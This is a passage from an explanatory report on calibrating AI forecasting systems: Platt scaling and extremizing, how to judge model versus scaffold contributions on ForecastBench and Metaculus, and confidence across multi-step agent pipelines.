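Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so log G is the average of the log-odds. Extremizing therefore gives

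corrected log-odds = d × (1/n) Σ log oᵢ = d × log G.

This is the Platt formula with a = d and b = 0, applied to the probability whose odds are G. For the hospital's five answers, G is 0.32, a probability of 24%. Doubling the log-odds squares the odds, which gives 0.10, a probability of about 9%. The tool shows 10% because it averages the probabilities before doubling the log-odds.

Extremizing is thus a Platt correction with the intercept fixed at zero and, often, the slope taken from theory. A zero intercept makes 50% the pivot, the forecast that the correction leaves unchanged. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) instead recommends using the base rate as the pivot. The Platt formula can do this with a nonzero intercept. For example, with a slope of 2, an intercept of 1.73 puts the pivot at the hospital's base rate of 15%.

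### Why ranking and resolution stay the same

A correction T is strictly increasing if T(p) is greater than T(p′) whenever p is greater than p′. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are both strictly increasing. AUROC depends only on which of two patients received the higher forecast. A strictly increasing correction preserves that order, so AUROC stays the same.

The proof for resolution uses the earlier split of the Brier score. Group k contains everyone with forecast pₖ; its share of all forecasts is wₖ and its event rate is qₖ. T gives everyone in a group the same new number, and it gives different groups different numbers. The groups therefore keep their members, their shares and their event rates. Only the forecast attached to each group changes:

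Brier score after correction = Σ wₖ(T(pₖ) − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

T appears only in the first term, the calibration error. The best possible correction reduces that term to zero, but a strictly increasing correction can do this only if event rates rise with the forecasts. For the ten patients, the lowest possible score is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. A lower score would require information that the forecasts don't contain.

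Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it can give different forecasts the same corrected value. Merging the 20% and 30% groups made their patients indistinguishable, which can lower resolution, though the loss is usually small. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) measures miscalibration as the improvement in the score after recalibration, and discrimination as the recalibrated forecast's remaining advantage over a constant forecast.

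A large experiment with current models agrees closely with the proof. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models up to 16 results from published biology data and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true, for example that a certain drug raises a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells. Half of the 6,000 test hypotheses had experimental support, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The researchers fitted Platt scaling separately in three fields of biology, estimating a and b on half of the cases and applying them to the other half.

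| Forecaster | Brier score before | Brier score after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 | 0.819 |

The first four models had no special training for the task, and all of them scored worse than the constant forecast. Recalibration cut their Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102, enough for all four to beat the constant forecast. AUROC moved by at most 0.003, and only because the two halves received slightly different corrections. The Ibis0 classifier is a version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained on the outcomes of other hypotheses. It kept its lead after all the models were recalibrated because training had improved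 how well it ranked hypotheses.

Part of the repair is probably specific to this benchmark. Its makers set the base rate at 50%, and the untrained models' probabilities were generally too low for that rate. The fitted intercept raises them, but the same adjustment would make forecasts too high in a laboratory where only one hypothesis in ten is correct. Igoe and colleagues warn that their procedure needs representative past outcomes from the same field, which don't exist for a new kind of experiment.

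*Pinocchio* (2026), a method for estimating how likely a language model's answers are to be right, shows the same limit in another setting. In subject areas missing from its training, Platt scaling reduced its calibration error from 27 points to 5. The method was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in those areas, and scaling did not improve that.

### Errors that cancel across groups

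A correction fitted to all forecasts together can be right on average but wrong for every group. Suppose a forecasting service gives a 60% chance to each of 200 events, 100 from source A and 100 from source B. 80 of the events from A happen and 60 of those from B, or 70% overall, so a calibration test shows an error of 10 points. The service then fits a correction that turns 60% into 70%. The test no longer shows an error, but the forecasts are now 10 points too low for source A and 10 points too high for source B.

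Source A's forecasts are still 10 points too low. Source B's forecasts were exactly right before the correction and are now 10 points too high. A customer who only asks questions that Source B answers now gets worse forecasts than before, even though the chart shows perfect calibration.

Separate corrections would show 80% for source A and 60% for source B, and would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. The proof above doesn't rule out this improvement, because such a correction uses the source as well as the forecast. It splits one group of forecasts into two with different event rates, which adds resolution. For models that revise program code, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) likewise proposes a separate Platt correction for each cluster of similar cases. The drawback is that each correction is based on fewer outcomes.

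Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reports biases of this kind in a system that searches the web and answers questions from the nine sources in ForecastBench. It tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a statistics database. Murphy's correction shares a slope and an intercept across all sources and adds an offset δₛ for each source s:

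corrected log-odds = a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b + δₛ

A penalty on large offsets keeps sources with few questions close to the shared correction. But an offset can only move all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, so making one source's forecasts more extreme and another's less extreme would require separate slopes. The two biases may also have come from different components, because in the configuration that Murphy compared with rival systems, a simple statistical model produced the DBnomics forecasts without the language model.

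The correction's effect depended on the model. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the Brier Index (0 to 100, higher is better) by 0.72 points, and the version with offsets raised it by 0.98. Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though that test was fairly lenient because the fitting data could include forecasts of the same question for other dates.

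### Corrections that go stale

A correction can become wrong when the model provider releases a new version, even if the integrator leaves the scaffold unchanged. Suppose events that the old model gave a 70% probability happened 81% of the time. The scaffold corrected for this by multiplying the model's log-odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. The new model is better calibrated, and events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. The scaffold still displays 81%, so the improvement in the model has made the system overconfident by 11 percentage points.

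The integrator needs time to notice an 11-point gap, because it takes about 66 outcomes at this forecast level before the gap is twice its standard error. For a readmission tool, each outcome is known only after 30 days.

Multiplying log-odds by √3 improved forecasts in one study and worsened them in another. In *AIA Forecaster*, it improved the Brier score of averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same factor to single forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, and the score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The studies used different models and questions, so the comparison can't show what caused the different results. One plausible explanation is that only the first study's forecasts were averaged, which pulls them towards the middle.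 Chance may also account for some of the deterioration, which was small and which the researchers tested for significance only against their own method.

The scaling also made forecasts of related events less consistent with each other. If a forecaster gives 70% to an event and 40% to its opposite, the two add up to 110%. After scaling by √3, they become 81% and 33%, which add up to 114%. Across sets of forecasts that should have added up to 100%, scaling increased the violations by 28%.

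For their own method, Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to reconcile the forecasts for a group of related questions, using the reasoning behind each forecast. The method reached a Brier score of 0.1375, an improvement of 9.3%. When they withheld the reasoning, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. This fits the proof well, because a function of the final probability can use only the information in that probability, and the reasoning contains evidence that the probability leaves out.

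A correction fitted to one set of data may not work elsewhere. *AIA Forecaster* compares Platt corrections fitted on its own benchmark and on another collection of questions. The correction fitted on the benchmark improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1071, while the one fitted on the other collection improved it to 0.1104, about half as much. Isotonic regression lost nearly all of its benefit, scoring 0.1097 when fitted on the benchmark and 0.1134 when fitted on the other collection. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, found that transfer between datasets and models is asymmetric. A correction may work when an integrator moves it from one model to another but fail in the opposite direction.

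### Shrinking towards the base rate

Pulling forecasts towards the base rate is the right repair for overconfidence, and it can also reduce noise. Yuan and colleagues pulled each forecast towards the average for its group of related questions, which improved their Brier score by 0.9%. Pulling forecasts too far produces good calibration figures by removing the differences between patients' forecasts.

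Suppose the hospital tool gives half its patients a 5% risk and the other half 35%. The actual return rates are 10% and 20%, so the base rate is 15%.

| Displayed risks | ECE (points) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 35% (raw) | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.1375 |
| 10% and 20% (correct) | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.1250 |
| 14% and 16% (shrunk) | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.1266 |
| 15% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 |

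An integrator who replaced the raw forecasts with 15% for every patient could truthfully report that both the calibration error and the Brier score had improved, but the doctor could no longer use the forecasts to decide whom to follow up.

The shrunk forecasts of 14% and 16% are harder to detect. They keep the patients in order, so anyone who knew the formula could undo the shrinking. But a calibration test with ten-point bins puts all these patients in the bin from 10% to 20%, where the average forecast and the return rate are both 15%, so the test shows no error. A doctor who arranges follow-up for forecasts above 18% would arrange none, even for the half of the patients whose risk is 20%.

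In the biology benchmark, the constant 50% forecast has no calibration error and a better Brier score than Claude Opus 5 had before recalibration. Anyone choosing between them on those two figures would have rejected Claude Opus 5, even though it could rank the hypotheses, unlike the constant forecast, and Platt scaling could largely fix its miscalibration.

### What the integrator has to record

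An auditor who knows the hospital tool's formula can reverse it by halving the log-odds of 10%, which gives 25%. That recovers the average, but not the five answers behind it or the reason for the factor of 2. An auditor cannot reverse a flat step in an isotonic correction even that far, because the step gives different inputs the same output. To find out what a transform did, an auditor needs records that the integrator made at the time.

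| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every raw forecast, the combined figure before and after the transform, and the eventual outcome | Whether the transform improved calibration or resolution on the same cases |
| The group each case belongs to, such as the ward or question source | Whether errors cancel between groups |
| The transform's formula, its parameters and the date of fitting | Whether the displayed figure follows from the combined one |
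| The cases used for fitting, with their dates and the configuration that produced them | Whether they resemble the cases the system now handles |
| The date and configuration of each new forecast | Whether the model or scaffold has changed since the fitting |

If the integrator also keeps the inputs, it can test a new model before switching. It runs the new model on past patients whose outcomes it knows, compares the raw forecasts with those outcomes, and refits the correction. This works well for private hospital records. It is riskier for elections or share prices, because a newer model's training data may include the results, which would make its raw forecasts more accurate in the test than on future events.

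## How much of an AI forecasting system's accuracy comes from its model?

Some developers of forecasting systems have published scores for the same questions before and after each stage, which the hospital's software firm never measured. In their results, finding the right information often improves accuracy more than anything the scaffold later does to the answers. Changing the model can also affect accuracy more than averaging and rescaling its answers. But the model's share of the accuracy varies, because a model that does well in one scaffold may do badly in another.

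### The AIA Forecaster, stage by stage

The investment firm Bridgewater described its AIA Forecaster in November 2025. The system answers yes-or-no questions about future events in three stages:

1. Ten agents, each a separate run of OpenAI's o3 model, research the question independently. Each agent chooses its own search queries, decides from the results what to look for next, and ends with a probability.
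2. A supervisor, which is another language-model agent, reads the ten lines of reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them. It then proposes a new probability. If it rates its confidence in the change as high, the proposal replaces the average of the ten forecasts. Otherwise the system keeps the average.
3. Platt scaling with a slope of √3 and no intercept moves the result away from 50%.

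The technical report *AIA Forecaster* gives Brier scores for several versions of the system on 498 questions from July 2024. It also gives the score of a panel of superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the agents, without search | 0.1230 |
| One agent, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
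| Supervisor that can search | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten agents, then Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median, not rescaled | 0.1110 |

Search improves the average by 0.0090, and averaging ten agents improves on a single agent by 0.0042. Platt scaling then improves the result by another 0.0064, all from better calibration.

Before this last step, Platt scaling, both the average and the supervisor scored slightly worse than the superforecasters; after it, the AI system scored better. A fair comparison therefore has to rescale the human forecasts too, which the Bridgewater team did. The best slope for the superforecasters, chosen with the outcomes known, was 1.72, almost exactly √3, and the AI system still scored better. Even without rescaling the humans, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and the team concluded only that the two were indistinguishable.

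The evidence for the supervisor is weaker than it appears in the table. A single forecast scores 0.1182 in the report's comparison of averaging methods but 0.1199 in its comparison of supervisors. Random variation between runs could explain this difference of 0.0017, but it is larger than the supervisor's advantage over the average, which is 0.0015. The complete system's reported score of 0.1076 is also the same as that of the average with Platt scaling, so it is hard to tell what the supervisor adds when Platt scaling is applied after it.

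A supervisor that only read the ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, and one that had to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191. Both did worse than the plain average, and the team found that models tend to give too much weight to outlying opinions. Only the supervisor that could search beat the average. Any gain from it probably comes from the extra information rather than from skill at judging other forecasts.

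### The same scaffold with different models

The Bridgewater team also tested different models in the same scaffold, without the supervisor. They used 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.1195, o3 0.1242, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters 0.1404, GPT-5 0.1412, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.1456 and GPT-4o 0.1485.

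The gap between the best and worst models is 0.0290. On the same questions, o3 scored 0.1324 on its own and the complete system built on it scored 0.1258, an improvement of 0.0066. The choice of model therefore mattered about four times as much as the scaffold in this test. The version without the supervisor did slightly better than the complete system, which is another reason to doubt the supervisor's value.

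The ranking still doesn't show which models are better in general. GPT-5 is newer than o3 but did much worse, perhaps because the team had developed the scaffold with o3. Sonnet 4's training data also ran later than o3's, so it may have contained hints about some of the earliest questions. All of these models are now well behind the most capable ones.

A fault in the scaffold can make a model look more skilled than it is. A seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.1076, better than all the others and better than the market price. The team found that 17% of the model's searches had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions. Search tools often return the current version of a page even when the user asks for an old one. In one case, a search limited to July 2024 returned a share price from July 2025. For the standard system, the team estimated that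 1.65% of search results leaked later information, and even a pessimistic correction worsened its score by less than 1%.

### What search and market prices supply

Live questions avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet. In August 2025, the team ran the system each night on open prediction markets, 64 of which closed within days. The system's Brier score on those 64 was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The market price scored 0.1111, but the sample is too small to tell whether the system with search was more accurate than the market.

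Removing search worsened the score by 0.26 here, compared with 0.009 on the questions from July 2024. One likely reason is that the older questions date from within a year of o3's training cutoff, while the live ones came more than a year after it. Markets that close within days may also depend unusually heavily on recent news. For 1,750 markets still open, the team could only measure the average squared distance from the market price, which was 0.0522 with search and 0.0910 without.

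A market price is a summary of other people's research. The team tested search and prices together on 76 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

| | No price in the prompt | Price in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096, so a model that received the price but could not search would have done better by repeating it. With search, the model did better than the price, even when the prompt left the price out. The best score alone, 0.075, does not show how much of the accuracy came from the traders.

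### ForecastBench and the parity claim

All the questions in that table came from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

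ForecastBench has two main leaderboards. For the baseline leaderboard, the institute runs models with simple prompts and no news or aggregation. On the tournament leaderboard, entrants may give models tools and extra information, train them further, and combine several models. A preliminary version of the tournament leaderboard covers only dataset questions, because those resolve sooner.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. For each system, the institute tested the hypothesis that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. None is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but that does not prove equality, because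 the data may be too noisy to reveal a difference.

Cassi's system also became the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for and filters recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning to produce the final forecast. Its rank is therefore evidence about the whole pipeline, and the leaderboard includes no version of Cassi with one part removed that would help show how much that part contributes.

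The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, so comparing them with AI forecasts on newer questions requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. It also notes that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which is more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead.

Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the comparison measures improving machines against a fixed set of human forecasts from 2024. The company sells its superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its points are sound. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas the company's normal method relies on discussion and updating. Some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from data series. The company also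 cited an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts.

*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes superforecasters who raised a further problem. New AI systems enter the benchmark every two weeks, and with enough attempts one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

New human forecasts would settle part of this dispute. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but for ForecastBench evidence he still linked to the July post.

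### The score for copying the price

ForecastBench puts a market price in the prompt for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. On the tournament leaderboard, a forecaster's adjusted score on market questions is its average squared error minus that of the market price on the day the forecast is due. ForecastBench converts this to an index on which higher is better:

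index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C is the market's average squared error over all the questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. Someone who submitted the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. The price in the prompt is ten days older, and its average squared error is about 0.0076 higher. Submitting that price unchanged gives an index of 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line.

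| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, no price in the prompt | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, price in the prompt | 68.1 |
| Price in the prompt, unchanged | 70.93 |
| Market price on the due date, unchanged | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models scored barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores about 50. The institute ran the same models on the same questions with and without the price, so the difference in scores is due to the price. Adding it raised the index in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points. Even then, the models would have scored better by repeating the price, because their changes to it were harmful on balance. The same was true of the AIA Forecaster's model without search.

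Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were at or below the copier line. In a larger set of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the market when tested alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters had also seen the market price, and some mentioned it in their explanations.

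These figures have several limitations. Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers cannot weigh the author's expertise or interests, although the code and method are public. The count of 442 sounds harsher than it is, because the test uses the due-date price, which was not in any prompt. Even an entry that copied the older price would tend to fall below the market. The copier line also moves, because C changes when new questions resolve.

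A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the system copied it. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions, but half of all market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would end up close to it. A system could also have looked up a newer price itself, and outside entrants don't publish their prompts.

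The analysis also explains why superforecasters appeared to get worse. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), they led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their index had fallen to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. Newer questions were harder for the market to predict, which raised C and lowered the index for any given adjusted score.

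The hospital could calculate its own copier line. If its record software already produces a readmission score and the tool puts that score in the prompt, the hospital should test whether the tool's figure predicts readmissions better than that score does.

### Metaculus keeps the prompt and changes the model

Researchers can attribute a difference in accuracy to the model only if they keep the rest of the system the same. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, makes this point about experiments that remove the language model from a time-series forecasting system. If researchers also change how the system prepares its data, they have tested a different system.

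The forecasting platform Metaculus follows the rule in one part of its benchmark but not in another. It runs major models on a fixed prompt, and it also holds tournaments in which developers enter forecasting bots of their own design (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). The spring 2026 tournament included 65 of the platform's own bots (Wilson, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, 2026). Each of these generally searches for news, gives the results to a model in a prompt of about 30 lines, asks for five forecasts and submits a combination of them.

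Metaculus ranked its bots by peer score, which measures accuracy relative to the other participants and averages zero. GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 8.9, GPT-5.2 with 8.6 and o3 with 8.5. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order at the top is uncertain. These results are better evidence about the models themselves than ForecastBench ranks are, but only within this scaffold. Metaculus notes that the prompt may suit some models better than others.

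A score belongs to a configuration, meaning a particular combination of model version, scaffold version and settings. All four of those bots except o3 ran with an explicit high-reasoning setting, which makes a model work through a problem at greater length before it answers. At its standard setting, GPT-5.1 scored 4.6, a drop of 6.8 points, which is larger than the gap between first and twelfth place. Metaculus ran eight such pairs, and the higher setting scored higher in all of them.

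In the open tournament, developers could change any part of their systems. One of Metaculus' simple bots came first in early 2025, and another came second out of 96 in the following quarter. In spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173, and according to Metaculus this was the first tournament in which none reached the top ten. Metaculus attributes the change to better scaffolds, which is plausible, but their effect is hard to separate from that of better models. Metaculus' best bot used GPT-5.1, while the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

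A comparison from the autumn 2025 tournament is cleaner because the bots shared a model. According to a synthesis by Metaculus (2026), the top five bots running GPT-5 beat the platform's simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. The best models were improving by about 0.9 points a month on the fixed prompt, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is equivalent to about nine months of model progress. At that rate, 5 points correspond to less than six months and 11 to more than twelve. The nine-month estimate probably overstates what a typical scaffold adds, because the comparison uses only the five most successful bots, some of which may have been lucky. Alexander more recently estimated that specialised systems are about six months ahead of general models.

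It is harder to say which parts of a scaffold help. For the spring tournament, Metaculus compared 33 features with the scores of up to 42 bots, and none was significantly related to score after correction for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest positive correlation (0.42), while extremizing had a negative one (−0.30). In the earlier synthesis, however, Platt scaling improved the Brier score of bots on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The results may differ because some developers extremized by a factor they had chosen in advance, although the survey cannot show this.

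The best bots are now close to the platform's professional forecasters. Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of professionals by taking 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the bots were less accurate. The bot team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That score is for the ten best bots, combined by Metaculus' aggregation rule. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Unlike ForecastBench, this contest gives humans and machines the same new questions. However, Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects that Metaculus' professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters.

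### Keeping the model and changing the scaffold

Experiments that changed the search method but kept the same model have found smaller effects than the AIA Forecaster's live test would suggest. In the spring tournament, eleven of Metaculus' bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different ways of searching. The bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro scored 3.5, and the one using the news service AskNews scored 3.2. The AskNews bot did better than the one with no research, but their confidence intervals overlapped. An older model may use search results poorly, and about 300 questions may be too few to reveal a moderate benefit.

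*SocietyBench* (2026), a set of forecasting questions about social events, tested three frameworks that organise a model's work into several steps or agents. All three ran on the same model, Doubao, and scored lower than Doubao alone, by 0.3 points overall with MiroFish, 1.3 with LangGraph and 2.9 with AutoGen. Most of the loss was in calibration, where AutoGen lost 5.8 points, while predictions of when events would happen barely changed. On the same calibration measure, the best and worst models without a framework were about 13 points apart.

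This fits the results for the AIA Forecaster's supervisors, where rearranging the reasoning without new searches didn't help either.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | What can take the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, stage by stage | Model and questions | One stage | That stage, with that model |
| AIA Forecaster with other models | Scaffold and questions | Model | The model, in that scaffold |
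| ForecastBench tournament leaderboard | Scoring rule | Model, scaffold and information | Only the complete system |
| ForecastBench with and without the price | Model and questions | The price in the prompt | The supplied information |
| Metaculus' own bots | Prompt and, usually, search | Model and its settings | The configuration, in a simple scaffold |
| Metaculus' open tournament | Questions | Model, scaffold and information | Only the complete system |

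The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard. ForecastBench would then lose its best evidence about models, because the scaffold varies least in that ranking.

None of these tests runs each of several models in each of several complete scaffolds on the same questions. In the scaffold of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, GPT-5 scored 0.017 worse than o3, yet it powered other developers' highly ranked bots in the autumn 2025 tournament. Testing both models in several scaffolds would show whether GPT-5 was the weaker forecaster or whether Bridgewater's scaffold didn't suit it.

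## Does a confidence figure survive a chain of steps or agents?

The hospital tool runs its five model calls in parallel, so a mistake in one answer doesn't affect the others, but many compound systems work in sequence. An AI agent might read a patient's notes, fetch the lab results, estimate the risk and book a follow-up visit, with each step relying on the ones before it. Even if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated at every step, its confidence in the whole task may be wrong, because the chance of success also depends on whether the steps tend to fail together.

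### Ten steps at 95%

How often a chain of steps succeeds depends on how the errors overlap as well as on how accurate each step is. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the task. If the errors are independent, all ten steps succeed in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of tasks. If every step fails on the same 5% of tasks, 95% of tasks succeed. If each step fails on a different 5%, only 50% succeed.

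For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the chance that both succeed as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With more than two steps, correlations between pairs no longer settle the answer. An exact rule exists for any length:

P(all steps succeed) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

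Here q_t is the chance that step t succeeds given that every earlier step did. If every step fails on the same tasks, q₁ is 95% and every later q_t is 100%. The common mistake is to multiply the unconditional success rates instead. The rule assumes that the agent can't repair a wrong step later, but agents that retry can.

Overconfidence at each step adds a second error. If an agent claims 95% confidence at each of ten steps but is right only 90% of the time, multiplying its claims gives a 60% chance that every step is right, while the true chance is 35% if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues found this effect in chains of four unrelated maths or trivia questions, where calibration errors of 16 to 20 points per question grew to between 36 and 53 points for the chain. In the one test with measurably correlated errors, overconfidence had about ten times as much effect as the correlation.

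Correlation mattered more in longer tasks. The same researchers ran a small Qwen model in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the measured success rates predicted that 49% of runs would get through 20 steps without an error, but 62% did. At 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. Multiplying accurate step figures was too pessimistic here. Overconfident step figures would make the estimate too high, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

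### Guarantees for a whole pipeline

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee instead of a single probability. For example, a system that assigns diagnosis codes could return a set of possible codes, with a guarantee that at least 90% of such sets contain the right one.

To build a prediction set, a developer takes cases with known answers that the model did not train on and scores how badly the right answer fits the model's output in each one. With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. For a new case, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold. The 90% guarantee holds if the new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means they come from the same population.

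If three such stages run in a row, each with 90% coverage, the guarantee for all three together is only 70%, because in the worst case their failures never overlap. (With independent failures it would be 73%.) The Bonferroni correction gives a joint guarantee of 90% by dividing the permitted 10% failure rate equally among the stages. Three stages are allowed 3.3% each, so each needs about 96.7% coverage, and ten stages would need 99% each. The correction works however the errors depend on each other. It is conservative when they tend to coincide, as *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes, so the sets can be larger than necessary.

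*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) calibrates the chain directly. It takes the worst stage score from each past case and uses these scores to set one threshold. Every stage's score is under the threshold exactly when the worst score is, so the ordinary guarantee for a single score covers the whole chain.

Kotte tried this on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to a knowledge base and classifies them. With a 90% target, joint coverage was 86.5% when each stage had its own 90% threshold, 93.4% with the Bonferroni correction and 96.4% with the new method.

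These results are weaker than they look. The scores measure each stage's confidence in its own predicted label, when they should measure how well the true label fits. The 96.4% is therefore the share of sentences on which all three stages were confident enough, and some of those labels may be wrong. With an 80% target, the method reached only 76.6%. The test sentences may simply have differed from the calibration sentences, since the first stage covered 86% of them but about 90% when Kotte mixed the two sets and split them again at random. The guarantee also holds only on average, and the new method covered 82% of the hardest fifth of sentences.

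Testing the stages separately can also miss the effect of bad inputs. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* that developers often calibrate a second module on correct inputs, although in use it receives the first module's imperfect output. For example, a risk model tested on hand-checked records may do worse on records that a language model extracted from notes.

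The simplest remedy is to treat the chain as one black box and calibrate it on complete cases. When developers have only separate data for each module, Gong and colleagues add the amount that upstream mistakes move the final output to the downstream module's error when its input is correct. If each of these two errors stays below its limit 95% of the time, their sum stays below the sum of the limits at least 90% of the time. The resulting intervals are safe but can be very wide.

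### What should an agent's confidence predict?

When an agent reports 80% confidence at its sixth step, the figure could be the probability that this step is right or that the whole task will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) argues for the second. Long tasks usually have many valid routes, so it is often unclear whether a single step was right, whereas the outcome is clear. Someone deciding whether to let the agent continue also cares mainly about the outcome.

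A model's confidence in its individual steps and its confidence in the whole task can be wrong in opposite directions. Late in Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, both models they tested were underconfident about the steps and overconfident about the task. An integrator therefore has to check each figure separately.

An agent can also be uncertain about the request itself. If a customer asks for "a shirt" without giving a size, the agent may be confident in its search but unsure what to buy. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has agents report two figures, one for the action and one for how incomplete the request is. In a version of ALFWorld where half the tasks lacked important details, reporting two figures instead of one improved the F1 score, a measure of how accurately agents asked for clarification, by 73% averaged across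 five models.

### Estimating success from the whole run

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes *Holistic Trajectory Calibration* (HTC), which estimates the probability that a finished run succeeded. HTC takes the probabilities the model gave to each fragment of text it wrote and turns them into 48 features, such as how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, its level at the start and end, and the length of the run. A logistic regression converts these features into the estimate. The researchers chose such a simple model because runs with known outcomes are hard to collect, and larger models overfit them.

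The table shows calibration error in points, followed by AUROC, on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE). The HTC row is for the version that drops unhelpful features.

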